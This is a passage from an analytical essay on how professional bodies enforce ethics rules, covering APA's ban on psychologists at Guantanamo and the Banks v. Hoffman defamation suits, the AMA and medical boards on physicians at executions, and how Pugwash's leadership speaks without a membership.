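Oddly, the council's resolution states the rule about Guantanamo only in the prescribed text of a letter that APA was to send to the president and other officials. The letter was to say that psychologists violate APA policy if they work at Guantanamo, at secret CIA prisons or on ships in international waters, unless they treat military personnel or meet the exceptions in the 2008 ballot. Dan Aalbers, who drafted the original resolution, saw no need to repeat a rule that the members had already passed. The ballot had lacked a way to determine which prisons were unlawful, and the council supplied one by relying on the UN's torture committee and special rapporteur.

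### Whether APA can enforce it

Like the council's earlier resolutions, the ban was not part of the ethics code, so APA could not expel a member for ignoring it. After the vote, APA asked for comments on a change to the code's standard on avoiding harm (3.04) that would make the ban enforceable. The amended standard was much narrower than the ban. When APA wrote to President Trump to explain its rules (American Psychological Association, 2017), the code prohibited taking part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading behaviour, but the rule against being in the room during an interrogation was still only in the resolution.

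| What a psychologist might do | 2015 resolution | Ethics code in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Take part in torturing a detainee | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sit in on a national security interrogation | Forbidden | No specific rule |
| Treat Guantanamo detainees for the military | Forbidden | No specific rule |
| Treat soldiers at Guantanamo | Allowed | No specific rule |

So an ethics complaint against an interrogation adviser would still have to show how badly the detainee suffered, the question that had made the old guidelines so hard to apply. In August 2017, a commission that APA had set up after the scandal recommended reading the code in light of policies passed by the members or the council. According to Soldz, the board ignored this and cut back ethics enforcement, although the commission had asked for more of it. The ban is an advisory guideline on the scale of penalties, and APA is not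 publicly known to have disciplined anyone under it.

### The military withdraws its psychologists

Even so, the military changed its practice. In October 2015 APA sent letters asking the government to withdraw psychologists from interrogations and from the prohibited sites. Physicians for Human Rights (2015) welcomed the letters as a return to the profession's values. In December General John Kelly, whose command included Guantanamo, ordered psychologists out of all roles involving detainees.

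Defense Department officials told the New York Times that the order was meant to protect psychologists from losing their licences, since many states use APA's ethics code in their licensing requirements. APA itself had little power to punish psychologists, but a state licensing board could end a career, and the military acted before knowing whether any board would treat a violation of the resolution as a violation of the code. That same month, APA officials told the department in a conference call that council resolutions were not enforceable. The department was not persuaded that the ban was right, and in January 2016 it sent APA a formal reply asking it to consider several objections.

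The reversal changed conduct more than the psychiatrists' refusal in 2006, which had mainly moved the work to psychologists. It also reached beyond what many people thought of as interrogation, because it removed psychologists who provided therapy.

### The attempt to let them back

In August 2018 APA's military psychology division asked the council to let uniformed psychologists treat detainees "in a health care role". The proposal would have kept the ban on assisting interrogations. Colonel Sally Harvey, a past president of the division, told the New York Times that if a detainee wants to talk to a psychologist at two in the morning on a Sunday, "he should have that access", because detainees have so few other choices. The prison at Guantánamo had doctors, nurses and psychiatrists but no psychologists to provide talk therapy. APA policy allowed independent psychologists to treat the forty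 remaining prisoners, but the military did not admit civilian psychologists, as The Intercept's *Psychologists Vote Not to Return to Guantánamo Amid Heated Debate* pointed out.

Opponents doubted that a prisoner could trust a military psychologist after what others in the profession had done. Stephen Xenakis, a retired brigadier general, had reported in 2011 that medical staff at Guantanamo routinely failed to diagnose post-traumatic stress and attributed prisoners' symptoms to personality disorders or the ordinary strain of confinement. Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, argued that keeping independent psychologists out itself violated international law and that APA should not weaken its rules to accommodate that exclusion. There was also some reason to think the proposal would not stop at therapy, because its supporters had sought in an earlier memo to let psychologists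 take part in "the practice and policy of humane interrogations".

APA's board backed the proposal a few weeks before the meeting. When opposition grew, its leaders tried to postpone the decision, but the council insisted on voting and defeated the proposal by 105 to 57, according to *Psychologists’ Group Maintains Ban on Work at Military Detention Facilities* (Carey, 2018). More than a third of those voting were willing to relax a policy the council had adopted almost unanimously in 2015.

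Harvey's argument deserves more weight than her opponents gave it. The people harmed by the ban were prisoners who had no vote in APA, and a detainee who distrusted military psychologists could have declined to see one. However, the military could have solved the problem by admitting civilian therapists, who would have had no duty to the prison. During the debate, Soldz brought up the more than 700 released detainees, whom psychologists could treat without breaking any rule. APA's leaders promised a committee on their care, but Soldz wrote that nothing had come of it by 2021.

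A month after the vote, APA's president wrote to the Pentagon's health affairs office, repeating the ban but adding that council resolutions are "aspirational statements" that APA cannot enforce. In September 2019 the Defense Department issued new guidance that again allowed licensed clinical psychologists to assess detainees and advise their interrogators. The guidance made the role voluntary and did not mention APA. Soldz suspects that somebody at APA coordinated with the department but concedes that he cannot confirm it. The department did not need such help, because it had known since December 2015 that APA could not enforce the resolution. It is not publicly known whether any of these advisers work at Guantanamo. Soldz asked the prison's press office and months later had received no reply.

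### The military psychologists' case against the report

The Society for Military Psychology, APA's military division, has never accepted the investigation or the ban. The society's task force concluded that APA was making "reactive and aggressive" policy changes based on a report that cost almost $5 million and whose accuracy and completeness were in doubt. In its view, the ban kept psychologists out of work that protects the country and its soldiers. Its main factual charge, which Banks and his colleagues had made earlier, was that Hoffman left out strict Defense Department rules already in force in 2005.

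Soldz and Reisner published a rebuttal of this charge. Soldz also cites an April 2020 decision by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which found that interrogators' treatment of the Guantanamo detainee Djamel Ameziane over several years amounted to torture. The decision is good evidence that any strict rules on paper did not protect him, but it does not show what APA officials knew about those rules when they wrote their own.

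The complaints about procedure are harder to answer. Banks, Dunivin, James and Newman objected that APA refused to let them see Hoffman's interview notes, and they called the report a "prosecutorial brief". Hoffman did interview people he criticised, but his report became public, with damaging conclusions about their motives, before any independent panel had heard their side. The AMA, by contrast, holds a hearing before it expels anyone. When APA rehired Hoffman in 2016, former chairs of its ethics committee protested that he had a conflict of interest. They were right, because he would have been judging his own work. In April 2019 the society's leaders were still asking the board for a substantive response to their criticisms.

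In a less reasonable part of the counterattack, three military psychologists filed an ethics complaint against Reisner in 2018, essentially for commenting on military psychology without having served. The ethics committee dismissed it some months later, after he had spent dozens of hours on his defence.

### Banks v. Hoffman

Starting in February 2017, Banks, Dunivin, James, Newman and Behnke filed defamation suits in Ohio, Massachusetts and the District of Columbia against the APA, Hoffman and his law firm. The Ohio court dismissed the suit there for lack of jurisdiction. The Massachusetts suit, which also named Soldz as a defendant, was on hold in 2021. The District of Columbia suit, *Banks v. Hoffman*, has gone furthest. Its remaining plaintiffs are Banks, Dunivin and James, the three retired military psychologists.

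The defendants relied on the District's law against "strategic lawsuits against public participation", or SLAPPs, which are suits meant to silence critics by burdening them with legal costs. A defendant must first show that the claim arises from advocacy on an issue of public interest. The court must then dismiss the claim unless the plaintiff shows that it is likely to succeed. In the meantime, the law halts most discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. The trial court dismissed the psychologists' suit under this law.

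In September 2023 an appeals panel reversed the dismissal. Thompson (2023) wrote for the panel in *Banks v. Hoffman* that the District's elected council had no power to restrict discovery in this way. The full court set that ruling aside and heard the appeal itself. On 13 November 2025 it unanimously upheld the law, though it acknowledged that the question was close (District of Columbia Court of Appeals, *Banks v. Hoffman*, 2025). It did not consider whether the Hoffman report was defamatory, and it returned the plaintiffs' other arguments to the panel.

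On 15 May 2026 the panel again reversed the dismissal and sent the case back for discovery. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), a press freedom group that wants the ruling overturned, describes three disputed points:

- A public official who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The panel thought a reasonable juror could read a Defense Department guidance document of March 2005 as contradicting the Hoffman report. The Reporters Committee replies that choosing one reasonable reading of an ambiguous document is not malice.
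- The trial court must look again at whether each plaintiff was a public official at all. A plaintiff who was not would have less to prove.
- APA's general counsel had emailed the council a link to a web page. The panel left open whether such a link can count as publishing the report again to a new audience, which could make APA liable a second time. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that also supports the defendants, notes that the link did not even lead to the report itself, but to a page with more than 170 further links.

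The ruling allows the psychologists to gather evidence to try to prove that the report was false, but it does not find that it was. The defendants asked the full court to rehear the case, and briefs supporting that request followed in June 2026. The chronology in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Banks v. Hoffman* (2023) ends with those briefs and records no decision on the request.

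The case is a serious warning to any society thinking of investigating itself. APA paid for an outside inquiry, opened its files and accepted a very embarrassing result. It is still in court over the inquiry more than nine years after the first suit. TechFreedom cites an estimate that defeating even a meritless defamation suit costs between $21,000 and $55,000. This case, with its many appeals, must have cost far more, and a small learned society might not survive a similar one.

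The lawsuits also give a society a reason to stop talking about what it found. APA's officials have mostly avoided the subject since the plaintiffs sued, which Soldz finds understandable. But in 2017 the new chief executive blamed the torture programme on "two rogue psychologists" who had worked for the CIA. The president for 2019 later told an interviewer that "APA was not collaborating", which directly contradicted the report APA had commissioned.

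Investigating in private would avoid some of this risk, but it would not have convinced members who had heard ten years of reassurances from APA's staff. It is safer to let the people concerned respond before publication, publish the documents along with the findings, and draw few conclusions about motive. Hoffman's lawyers published thousands of pages of supporting documents. The emails showing that Behnke sent drafts to Banks for approval would have been damning even without a theory of his motive.

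## Physicians' bodies and executions

The AMA has held since 1980 that physicians must not take part in executions, whereas the APA changed its policy on interrogations several times in little more than a decade. The AMA's rule came two years before a US state first executed a prisoner by lethal injection. Physicians have still taken part in virtually every state that uses the method, according to *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions* (2009) by Ty Alper, a law professor at Berkeley. Voluntary associations, a licensing board and a certifying board have all opposed physicians' participation, but the penalties they could impose differed greatly.

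### What the AMA's rule covers

The rule is part of the association's Code of Medical Ethics. Its current version, the AMA's *Capital Punishment* (2022), defines participation as any act that would directly cause the prisoner's death, would help another person to cause it, or could automatically trigger the execution. It also gives examples of acts that count as participation and acts that do not.

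| Matter | A physician may not | A physician may |
|---|---|---|
| The injection | Choose injection sites, start intravenous lines, prescribe, prepare or give the drugs, test the equipment, or advise the team | No exceptions |
| Monitoring and death | Monitor vital signs, on site or remotely | Certify the death once another person has declared it |
| Attendance | Attend or observe as a physician | Watch in a private capacity, for instance because the prisoner asks |
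| Sedatives | Prescribe or give them as part of the execution procedure | Give them beforehand, at the prisoner's request, to relieve pain or anxiety |
| Fitness for execution | Determine that a prisoner is competent to be executed | Testify about diagnoses that bear on competence |
| Psychosis | Treat a prisoner to restore competence for execution, unless a commutation order comes first | Treat a prisoner to relieve extreme suffering |

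To follow the code on most of these acts, physicians only need to know which act they are performing, as with the psychiatrists' rule on interrogation. Giving sedatives and treating psychosis are harder cases, because the code allows a drug for one purpose and forbids it for another. A doctor may treat a psychotic prisoner who is suffering terribly, and the treatment may make the prisoner well enough to execute. The code calls for an independent examiner to do any reassessment, which keeps the treating doctor out of the decision but does little for the prisoner.

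### Neutral on the death penalty, more or less

The code leaves opinions on capital punishment to each physician's conscience. American Medical News (2004), the association's newspaper, noted that the policy takes no position on the punishment itself. According to Psychiatric News' *AMA Wrong on Capital Punishment*, an AMA committee once explained that the association traditionally stays neutral on highly divisive nonmedical questions. But the committee also held that physicians cannot disregard the public health implications of executing innocent people, which comes close to an opinion on the punishment.

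The AMA came closer still in a brief to the US Supreme Court in *Bucklew v. Precythe*, decided in 2019. The brief formally supported neither party, but a supporter of the death penalty would be unlikely to consider it neutral. According to Henry's *AMA to Supreme Court*, the brief called the idea of a scientific, almost antiseptic execution a delusion that "cheapens life and makes its extinction easier".

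The Bucklew case also shows how a rule meant to keep doctors from harming prisoners can deprive a prisoner of evidence he needs. Russell Bucklew, on death row in Missouri, had a rare disease that caused blood-filled tumours, and he feared choking on his own blood during a lethal injection. He asked for lethal gas instead. Missouri objected that he had offered no testimony directly comparing the two methods. His expert, the anesthesiologist Joel Zivot, had refused to compare them because he thought it unethical to help choose a way of killing someone, and the AMA's brief confirmed that such testimony would count as participation. Bucklew lost 5 to 4 because he had not proved that gas would be significantly less painful. The ruling did not mention the AMA's brief, and he might have lost even with such testimony.

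The court had relied on the profession's ethics to rule against prisoners before. In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), the plurality rejected the argument that Kentucky needed an anesthesiologist to check that prisoners were unconscious. It called this an argument against the whole procedure, because both Kentucky law and the profession's own guidelines barred anesthesiologists from taking part.

### Expulsion, and a rule few doctors knew

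At most, the AMA can expel a doctor who breaks the rule, and when Alper wrote, only about 20 percent of US doctors were members. State medical associations, many of which have copied the rule, have no stronger penalty. One association could not expel a Georgia physician accused of assisting at executions because his membership had lapsed. Similarly, the APA could not discipline James Mitchell because he had resigned.

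Nor could the rule have much influence on doctors who had never heard of it. The internist Neil Farber and colleagues surveyed US physicians twice. In the survey they published in 2000, nearly 500 physicians replied, of whom 80 percent thought that at least one of the acts forbidden by the AMA was acceptable and 53 percent accepted five or more. The second survey, published in 2001, asked physicians what they would do themselves. Of the 1,000 who received it, 413 replied:

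- 41 percent would perform at least one forbidden act.
- 25 percent would perform five or more.
- 3 percent knew of any guidelines on the subject.

More than half of the physicians in the second survey did not reply, and ticking a box is much easier than giving a lethal injection, so the figures probably overstate how many would do it. But they still make it hard to present the AMA's rule as the profession's settled conviction. They also do not show how many of the willing physicians would have changed their minds if they had known of the rule. An association can more easily inform its members of a rule than expel them for breaking it.

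### North Carolina threatens the licence

Only one licensing board has publicly threatened to discipline doctors over executions. On January 18, 2007, the North Carolina Medical Board declared that taking part in an execution violated medical ethics. State law required the prison's physician to be present, so the board promised not to punish a doctor merely for being there. It would discipline a physician who did or said anything beyond what the law required, or who made the execution easier. Its list of forbidden acts closely followed the AMA's.

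The policy halted three executions within three weeks, according to *Medical board decision suspends executions in NC* (2007). The state first tried to accommodate the board by giving the doctor no active role, but a judge ruled that this change needed the approval of the governor and other elected officials. On February 6, those officials approved a protocol that made the conflict worse by requiring a licensed physician to monitor the prisoner's essential body functions and report undue pain to the warden. The board prohibited physicians from monitoring vital signs, so no doctor could obey both the board and the protocol.

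On March 6 the state's Department of Correction told a court that it could not execute Allen Holman three days later, because no physician would risk being disciplined. The court cancelled the execution. The board had not taken away any licences, but the possibility was enough, as it was at Guantanamo in 2015.

On the same day, the department sued the board (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board*). In September the trial judge, Donald Stephens, ruled for the department. He wrote that an execution "is not a medical event or medical procedure" (quoted in American Medical News, 2007), and so the board had no jurisdiction over it. But he also thought that the legislature wanted a doctor there for tasks that only a doctor is qualified to do, such as making sure that the prisoner does not suffer needlessly. It is odd to hold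 that the state needs a physician for their medical skill but that the body regulating that skill has no say. The state's medical society, a voluntary association that agreed with the AMA's rule, did not comment on the ruling.

The state supreme court upheld the decision by 4 to 3 on May 1, 2009. The majority reasoned that the legislature had both written the death penalty law and created the board, so letting the board punish participation "would elevate the created Medical Board over the creator General Assembly". The dissenters thought the majority was itself taking away a power the legislature had granted. They wrote that any such change was "a matter for the General Assembly which granted it, not for the courts", as quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Board's Ban on Doctor Participation* (2025). The dissent has some force,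 because the board had deliberately left unpunished the one thing the statute plainly required, a doctor's presence.

The board's spokeswoman told WFAE (2009), a local radio station, that the board's view of the ethics had not changed, but that it could now do very little to keep doctors out of executions. American Medical News' *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009) reported that the policy had been the only one of its kind in the country. Deborah Denno, a law professor at Fordham, expected the ruling to discourage other boards. Fordham Law News' *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009) reproduced her remarks that most medical boards had been "very passive" and that bad publicity for the profession usually got them involved.

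The legislature later settled the matter, and by April 2015 state law barred licensing boards from disciplining any health professional who helps with an execution, as Churchill and Bedford (2015) explained to lawmakers in *House Bill 774*. The bill they analysed became law that August as the North Carolina General Assembly's *Restoring Proper Justice Act* (2015), which allows a medical professional other than a physician to monitor the injection. The bill's definition covered nurses, physician assistants and paramedics, and it required a physician only to be on the premises to pronounce the prisoner dead. The legislature opened the work to other professions, as the Defense Department had done with interrogations.

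North Carolina has carried out no executions since August 2006. The board was not responsible for all of that, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse attributes it to unrelated reasons. Those reasons may not be entirely unrelated, though. In 2009 the obstacle was a lawsuit by prisoners over the protocol that the governor and his colleagues had taken up in response to the board's policy and then approved.

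### Why other boards have not followed

Alper read the laws governing medical boards in all 50 states to find out how many could discipline a doctor for taking part. He found that a board would have to clear three hurdles:

1. The state's rules must let the board punish breaches of the AMA's code. Only seven states with the death penalty mentioned the code at all. Ohio and Kentucky did so by statute, and Maryland, Mississippi, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Tennessee by regulation. Maryland's board could consider the AMA's guidelines but was not bound by them.
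2. No law may protect the doctor. Illinois passed one of the first such laws after opponents of the death penalty asked its board in 1994 to discipline the doctors who would help to execute the serial killer John Wayne Gacy. At least eight states had declared that lethal injection is not the practice of medicine, and many kept the names of execution teams secret, so that nobody knew whom to complain about.
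3. The death penalty statute must not itself provide for a physician. In all but two states it did.

Most boards, and perhaps all, therefore had no power to act. A board without a specific rule could try to invoke a general clause against departing from the profession's accepted practice, but Alper thought this hopeless because having a doctor present was the accepted practice at executions.

Efforts to discipline doctors who took part in executions had failed. In California, a group of doctors asked the courts in 1996 to declare that such colleagues should lose their licences. The appeal court reasoned that the legislature, having provided for physicians to attend executions, could not have meant to punish them for attending. In Georgia, Arthur Zitrin, a physician who campaigned against the death penalty, asked the medical board in 2005 to investigate doctors who had taken part. The board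 refused, and Zitrin and several colleagues sued. The trial judge remarked that the AMA "is simply a membership organization" and doubted that half of Georgia's doctors belonged to it. The plaintiffs lost, and the state legislature then passed its own law to protect participants.

By 2009, no medical board in the United States had disciplined a doctor for taking part in a lethal injection. State regulators normally enforce the AMA's code, but almost everywhere state law kept them from enforcing it on executions.

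### The anesthesiologists' certificate

Lethal injection imitates anesthesia, and states have looked for anesthesiologists to help. The *Statement on Physician Nonparticipation in Legally Authorized Executions* (2006) from the American Society of Anesthesiologists, the specialty's voluntary association, "strongly discourages" them from agreeing but attaches no penalty. The American Board of Anesthesiology, the private body that certifies them, adopted the AMA's rule as part of its own standards on February 15, 2010, nine months after the North Carolina ruling. It may now revoke the certificate of an anesthesiologist who takes part in a lethal injection.

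The American Board of Anesthesiology explained its reasons in *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014). Like the AMA, it said it took no position on the death penalty. It was concerned that patients might confuse "the death chamber with the operating room", since the drugs and the person giving them could be the same in both.

A certifying board is in some ways better placed than a licensing board to enforce such a rule. No legislature created it, so the reasoning that defeated the North Carolina board does not apply, and an anesthesiologist cannot escape by letting a membership lapse. Losing the certificate could also easily harm a doctor more than expulsion from the AMA. But the policy covers only anesthesiologists. States can hire a doctor from another specialty, or a retired one who no longer needs a certificate. The laws that hide the names of execution teams hamper a private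 board as much as a public one, and the board's 2014 commentary mentions no revoked certificates. It is difficult to judge whether the threat has kept many anesthesiologists away, because those who stay away leave no record and states conceal the names of those who take part.

### The case for taking part

The best argument for allowing doctors to help with executions is that they might spare the prisoner pain. When Alper wrote, states typically used three drugs: one to make the prisoner unconscious, one to paralyze them and one to stop the heart. If the first drug failed, the prisoner would suffocate and feel the third drug burning but could not move or cry out. Someone trained in anesthesia might notice this when a prison guard probably would not.

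David Waisel, an anesthesiologist in Boston, argued on these grounds that the profession should let doctors take part as much as necessary "to ensure a good death". He thought it was cruel to permit executions but keep away the people who could make them humane. Carlo Musso, a physician who assisted at executions in Georgia, told the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande that a condemned prisoner was like any dying patient, "except his cancer is a court order". Kenneth Baum, another defender of participation, went further, arguing that the doctor who abandons a dying prisoner is the one who breaks the profession's ethics. Alper did not go that far, but he doubted that boards should intervene against doctors trying to relieve suffering.

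Musso's comparison is moving but omits important differences. A cancer doctor would cure the patient if they could, and the patient may refuse treatment, whereas a doctor at an execution helps to bring about the death of a prisoner who cannot refuse. In *Lethal Injection and Physicians* (2007), Black and Sade oppose participation on the grounds that an execution harms the prisoner with no offsetting benefit. They also hold that a physician who uses medical skill is bound by medical ethics whether or not the law calls the work medicine, which is a good reply to Judge Stephens. Their first argument is weaker against Waisel, because if the execution will happen anyway, the relevant comparison is between a painful death and a less painful one, and the prisoner plainly gains from the latter.

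The AMA's other argument is about trust. In its Supreme Court brief, it warned that patients who see physicians serving the state as killers may avoid care or withhold sensitive information. Waisel found no evidence of this, and doctors had by then taken part in hundreds of executions over almost three decades. If the damage were large, somebody should have noticed it. (Secrecy may have prevented it, of course, which would be an unflattering defence of the practice.)

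A more practical objection is that a doctor who agrees to a small role may not be able to keep to it. "Dr. A", a physician Gawande interviewed, had agreed only to monitor the prisoner's heart. Because he was there, the team turned to him when something went wrong, and he was soon placing intravenous lines himself. His case is a point in favour of the AMA's long list, which bans even watching as a physician. It also resembles the drift that military psychologists claimed to guard against at Guantanamo, though here the professional himself drifted.

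Both sides in court had aims beyond medical ethics. Lawyers for prisoners argued that the three-drug method was unconstitutional unless highly trained staff, often doctors, carried it out. States replied that doctors could not take part, although many states were quietly employing them. In early 2009, an organisation founded by Sister Helen Prejean, a well-known opponent of the death penalty, began urging licensing boards to declare participation unethical. Its stated aim was to make it "impossible for states to carry out their own protocols".

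### Whether decertification goes too far

In 2011 Lawrence Nelson and Brandon Ashby argued in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report that revoking a doctor's certificate for assisting at an execution goes too far. There are good arguments for their conclusion. A certificate is meant to show hospitals that a doctor is competent, and assisting at an execution does not make an anesthesiologist less able to care for patients. Taking part is legal, and Farber's surveys suggest that many colleagues would see nothing wrong with it. A doctor like Musso, who takes part because he feels that he should not abandon the prisoner, would also face the same penalty as one who does it for the fee.

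The board responds to the first point that certification has never been a mark of competence alone, because certified doctors must also meet its professional and ethical standards. It responds to the second that nobody should expect physicians to violate medical ethics "even if these acts are legal". That is surely right in general, since a code that forbade only what the law already forbids would be of little use. Almost none of the physicians in the second survey knew that any guidelines existed, so their answers are weak evidence of considered disagreement with the rule.

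The complaint that revocation is disproportionate is harder to dismiss. Losing a certificate can end a doctor's hospital career over conduct that endangers no patient and that thoughtful doctors defend. But the board's policy provides for disciplinary action "including revocation", which leaves room for a warning or a lesser measure after a first offence or where the motive was compassion. Nelson and Ashby's conclusion is convincing against automatic decertification, but much less so against keeping the power to revoke. Without that power, the board's rule would be like the AMA's since 1980, with a penalty that few participants need fear.

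### Tennessee in 2026

On May 21, 2026, staff at a Nashville prison tried to execute Tony Carruthers. A jury had convicted him of three 1994 murders, and he maintains his innocence. Tennessee was by then using a single sedative. Critics of the three-drug method had often recommended a single drug because the prisoner would be in little danger of severe pain if something went wrong. But the drug still has to enter a vein, and although the team placed a first line right away, it spent more than an hour trying and failing to place the backup.

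Mark Fowler, a physician under contract to the prison system, then tried to insert a central line, a tube that goes into a large, deep vein. Maria DeLiberato, a lawyer for Carruthers who was in the room, said that Fowler tried under the collarbone and then through the shoulder while Carruthers groaned in pain. Fowler had testified the previous October that he had not placed a central line in the 12 years since he stopped working in an emergency room and had not known it might be one of his duties, according to NPR's *After failed execution, health workers say Tennessee's method flouts medical ethics* (2026). Governor Bill Lee stopped the attempt and later gave Carruthers a one-year reprieve.

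Fowler told NPR that the doctor "does not participate in the execution" and only declares the person dead. DeLiberato's account contradicts this. Even the limited role Fowler described goes beyond the AMA's code, which allows a physician to certify a death only after someone else has declared it.

In July, Carruthers's sister filed a complaint against Fowler with the state's Department of Health. She accused him of violating medical ethics by taking part, of giving a local anesthetic without checking for allergies, and of continuing despite her brother's "visible agony and distress". The family also believes that Carruthers suffered a stroke. Ervin Yen, a retired cardiac anesthesiologist who has witnessed many executions, told the Associated Press that the attempts were very unlikely to have caused one, and that years without placing a central line do not necessarily disqualify a doctor.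 According to ABC News' *Complaint accuses doctor involved in failed Tennessee execution of violating ethics* (2026), the department keeps every complaint confidential until it files formal charges, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is investigating.

Tennessee is one of Alper's seven states, and its medical board had adopted the whole AMA code, which makes the state one of the few places where such a complaint could conceivably succeed. However, the board adopted it only "to the extent it does not conflict with state law", and the state's execution protocol calls for a physician. Courts in Georgia, California and North Carolina all sided with the death penalty statute in similar conflicts.

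Also in July, more than 40 Tennessee doctors and nurses wrote to Lee, asking him to pause executions and remove health workers from the procedure. They argued that a state that needs professionals to break their own code will get only those "willing to set aside their professional ethics", and that what happened to Carruthers was the predictable result. John Greer, a retired hematologist, said he could not imagine anyone who routinely places central lines agreeing to do so at an execution.

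If they are right about who agrees to take part, their argument is uncomfortable for the AMA too. A rule with no real penalty will mostly deter conscientious doctors, who tend to be the ones a prisoner would want, and leave the state with whoever remains. Defenders of participation could fairly conclude that the profession should let skilled doctors help. The letter instead proposed excluding all medical professionals, including nurses and pharmacists. That would at least prevent the substitution that North Carolina's legislature arranged, but the state would then need a method that requires no medical skill. If it let untrained staff look for the vein, the next prisoner could fare worse than Carruthers.

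Nine Republican state lawmakers also demanded a moratorium. Some of the senators in this group did not object to the death penalty itself but complained that its "incompetent administration" was helping its opponents. Lee refused, saying that the Department of Correction had done exactly what it should.

On September 30, Tennessee tried to execute Christa Pike. She was still alive and audibly snoring after two injections of pentobarbital, according to WSOC TV's *Christa Pike’s arms were swollen, burned and blistered after failed execution* (2026), and an ambulance took her to hospital. The protocol was the state's fourth in two decades, according to CBS News' *Botched executions came after multiple changes to Tennessee's lethal injection protocol* (2026). The state opened an investigation. Governor Bill Lee had rejected the health workers' appeal to medical ethics in the summer, and he halted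 executions for the rest of the year only after a second prisoner survived.

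## Pugwash: scientists who speak without a membership

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private international meetings where scientists and policy experts discuss how to reduce the danger of war and nuclear weapons. Unlike the APA and the AMA, which had to take positions in the name of members who disagreed with one another, Pugwash has no members. Its leaders invite people individually and keep the discussions confidential, and only a small governing body speaks publicly for Pugwash.

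### From the manifesto to Nova Scotia

The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and by 1954 fallout from such tests was alarming scientists in several countries. On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk called "Man's Peril". McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* explains that Russell thought the first step was an authoritative statement by scientists of what a nuclear war would do. He was a firm anti-communist, but he worked on the statement with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist. Albert Einstein signed it shortly before his death.

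Russell read the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) to an audience in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories, nine of them Nobel laureates, asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully, since the alternative might be the end of the human race. They also urged scientists to "assemble in conference to appraise the perils" of the new weapons.

Arranging the conference took two years. A plan to meet in India fell through because of the Suez crisis, and the organisers turned down the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis's offer to pay for a meeting in Monaco. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, then offered to host it in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came in July 1957. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *British Pugwash Group* counts seven Americans and three Soviet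 scientists among them, while Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, count four Soviet scientists.

### Who invites, who pays and who may speak

In December 1957 five scientists and thinkers formed a Continuing Committee to organise further meetings: Russell, the British physicist Cecil Powell, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat, the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn. The committee chose the place, the programme and the guests, often inviting people on a past participant's private recommendation. Anyone who had attended one conference counted as a "Pugwashite", but that did not guarantee another invitation.

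Participants could use what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who had said it. The committee also set aside small rooms for private talks and arranged banquets, picnics and walks, where a Soviet academician and an American adviser might speak more frankly than in a plenary session. Some of the programme is now public. Pugwash's *Conference Program* (2025) for its Hiroshima conference lists a panel on disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons as open and the Secretary General's report as closed.

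Eaton paid for the first meeting and continued to help in the early years. National groups, which numbered ten by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972, sent the committee an agreed sum each year. Under the charter that Pugwash (2026) adopted in April, money also comes from governments, foundations and individual donors. Governments therefore help fund a body that criticises them. As a safeguard, Pugwash promises in the charter to accept money only in ways that protect its independence.

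The committee disciplined people mainly by keeping its distance from them. It did so with Eaton, its first patron, when it thought he had broken its codes of behaviour. Kraft and Sachse relate that in the early 1960s it also came to regard Russell, the chemist Linus Pauling and the physicist Leo Szilard as troublesome, and all three became less involved. An organisation without members cannot expel anyone, but it can stop inviting people without drawing up charges or holding a hearing.

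Participants have no vote on what Pugwash says in public. Under the bylaws Pugwash (2025) adopted in September, three officers can jointly issue statements. The governing Council can do so only in exceptional cases, and must vote first on whether to speak and then on the text. Each vote requires either consensus or two-thirds of all Council members, not just of those voting. The Council had 41 people, according to an undated text on the blog of the Russian Pugwash Committee, so two-thirds would be 28 votes. If all 41 could vote, an ordinary decision could pass with 14 votes, because the quorum is half the voting members and only two-thirds of the votes cast are needed.

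| Text | Whose view it gives | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a workshop or conference | The people at that meeting, who may disagree | No vote by the Council |
| Officers' statement | The President, the Secretary General and the Council's chair | Those three together |
| Council statement | The Council | Consensus or two-thirds of all Council members, twice |

A consensus at a conference is useful mainly because participants can tell their governments about it afterwards. If American and Russian advisers privately agree that a way of monitoring weapons would work, neither government is committed to it, but both may hear of it from somebody they trust. The Council addresses its statements to the public and relies on the organisation's name. A Council statement does not show that the people at the last conference would agree with it. Pugwash (1979) also warned its newsletter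 readers that meeting reports gave only "the views of the individuals attending".

This design avoids the main complaint against societies that take positions, because nobody has paid dues to a body that then speaks in their name. But it leaves participants with very little power over the leadership. APA's members could force a ballot in 2008 and defeat their leaders, whereas the Pugwash Council elects its own members. A scientist who dislikes one of its statements can complain or decline the next invitation.

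### Black boxes and the test ban

Discussions of seismic monitoring before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 show what such meetings could contribute. By 1958 the American, Soviet and British governments were willing to discuss a ban on nuclear tests, but each wanted to be sure that the others would keep it. Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because an explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Scientists also had very little data, because only one underground test had taken place before government experts met in Geneva that summer. According to a history published by the United Nations, the experts proposed on-site inspections and a worldwide network of seismic stations with international staff.

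The Soviet government did not want many foreign inspectors on its territory. In August 1960 it offered three inspections, while the Americans had suggested twenty. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Two months later it walked out of the talks, after 353 meetings, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

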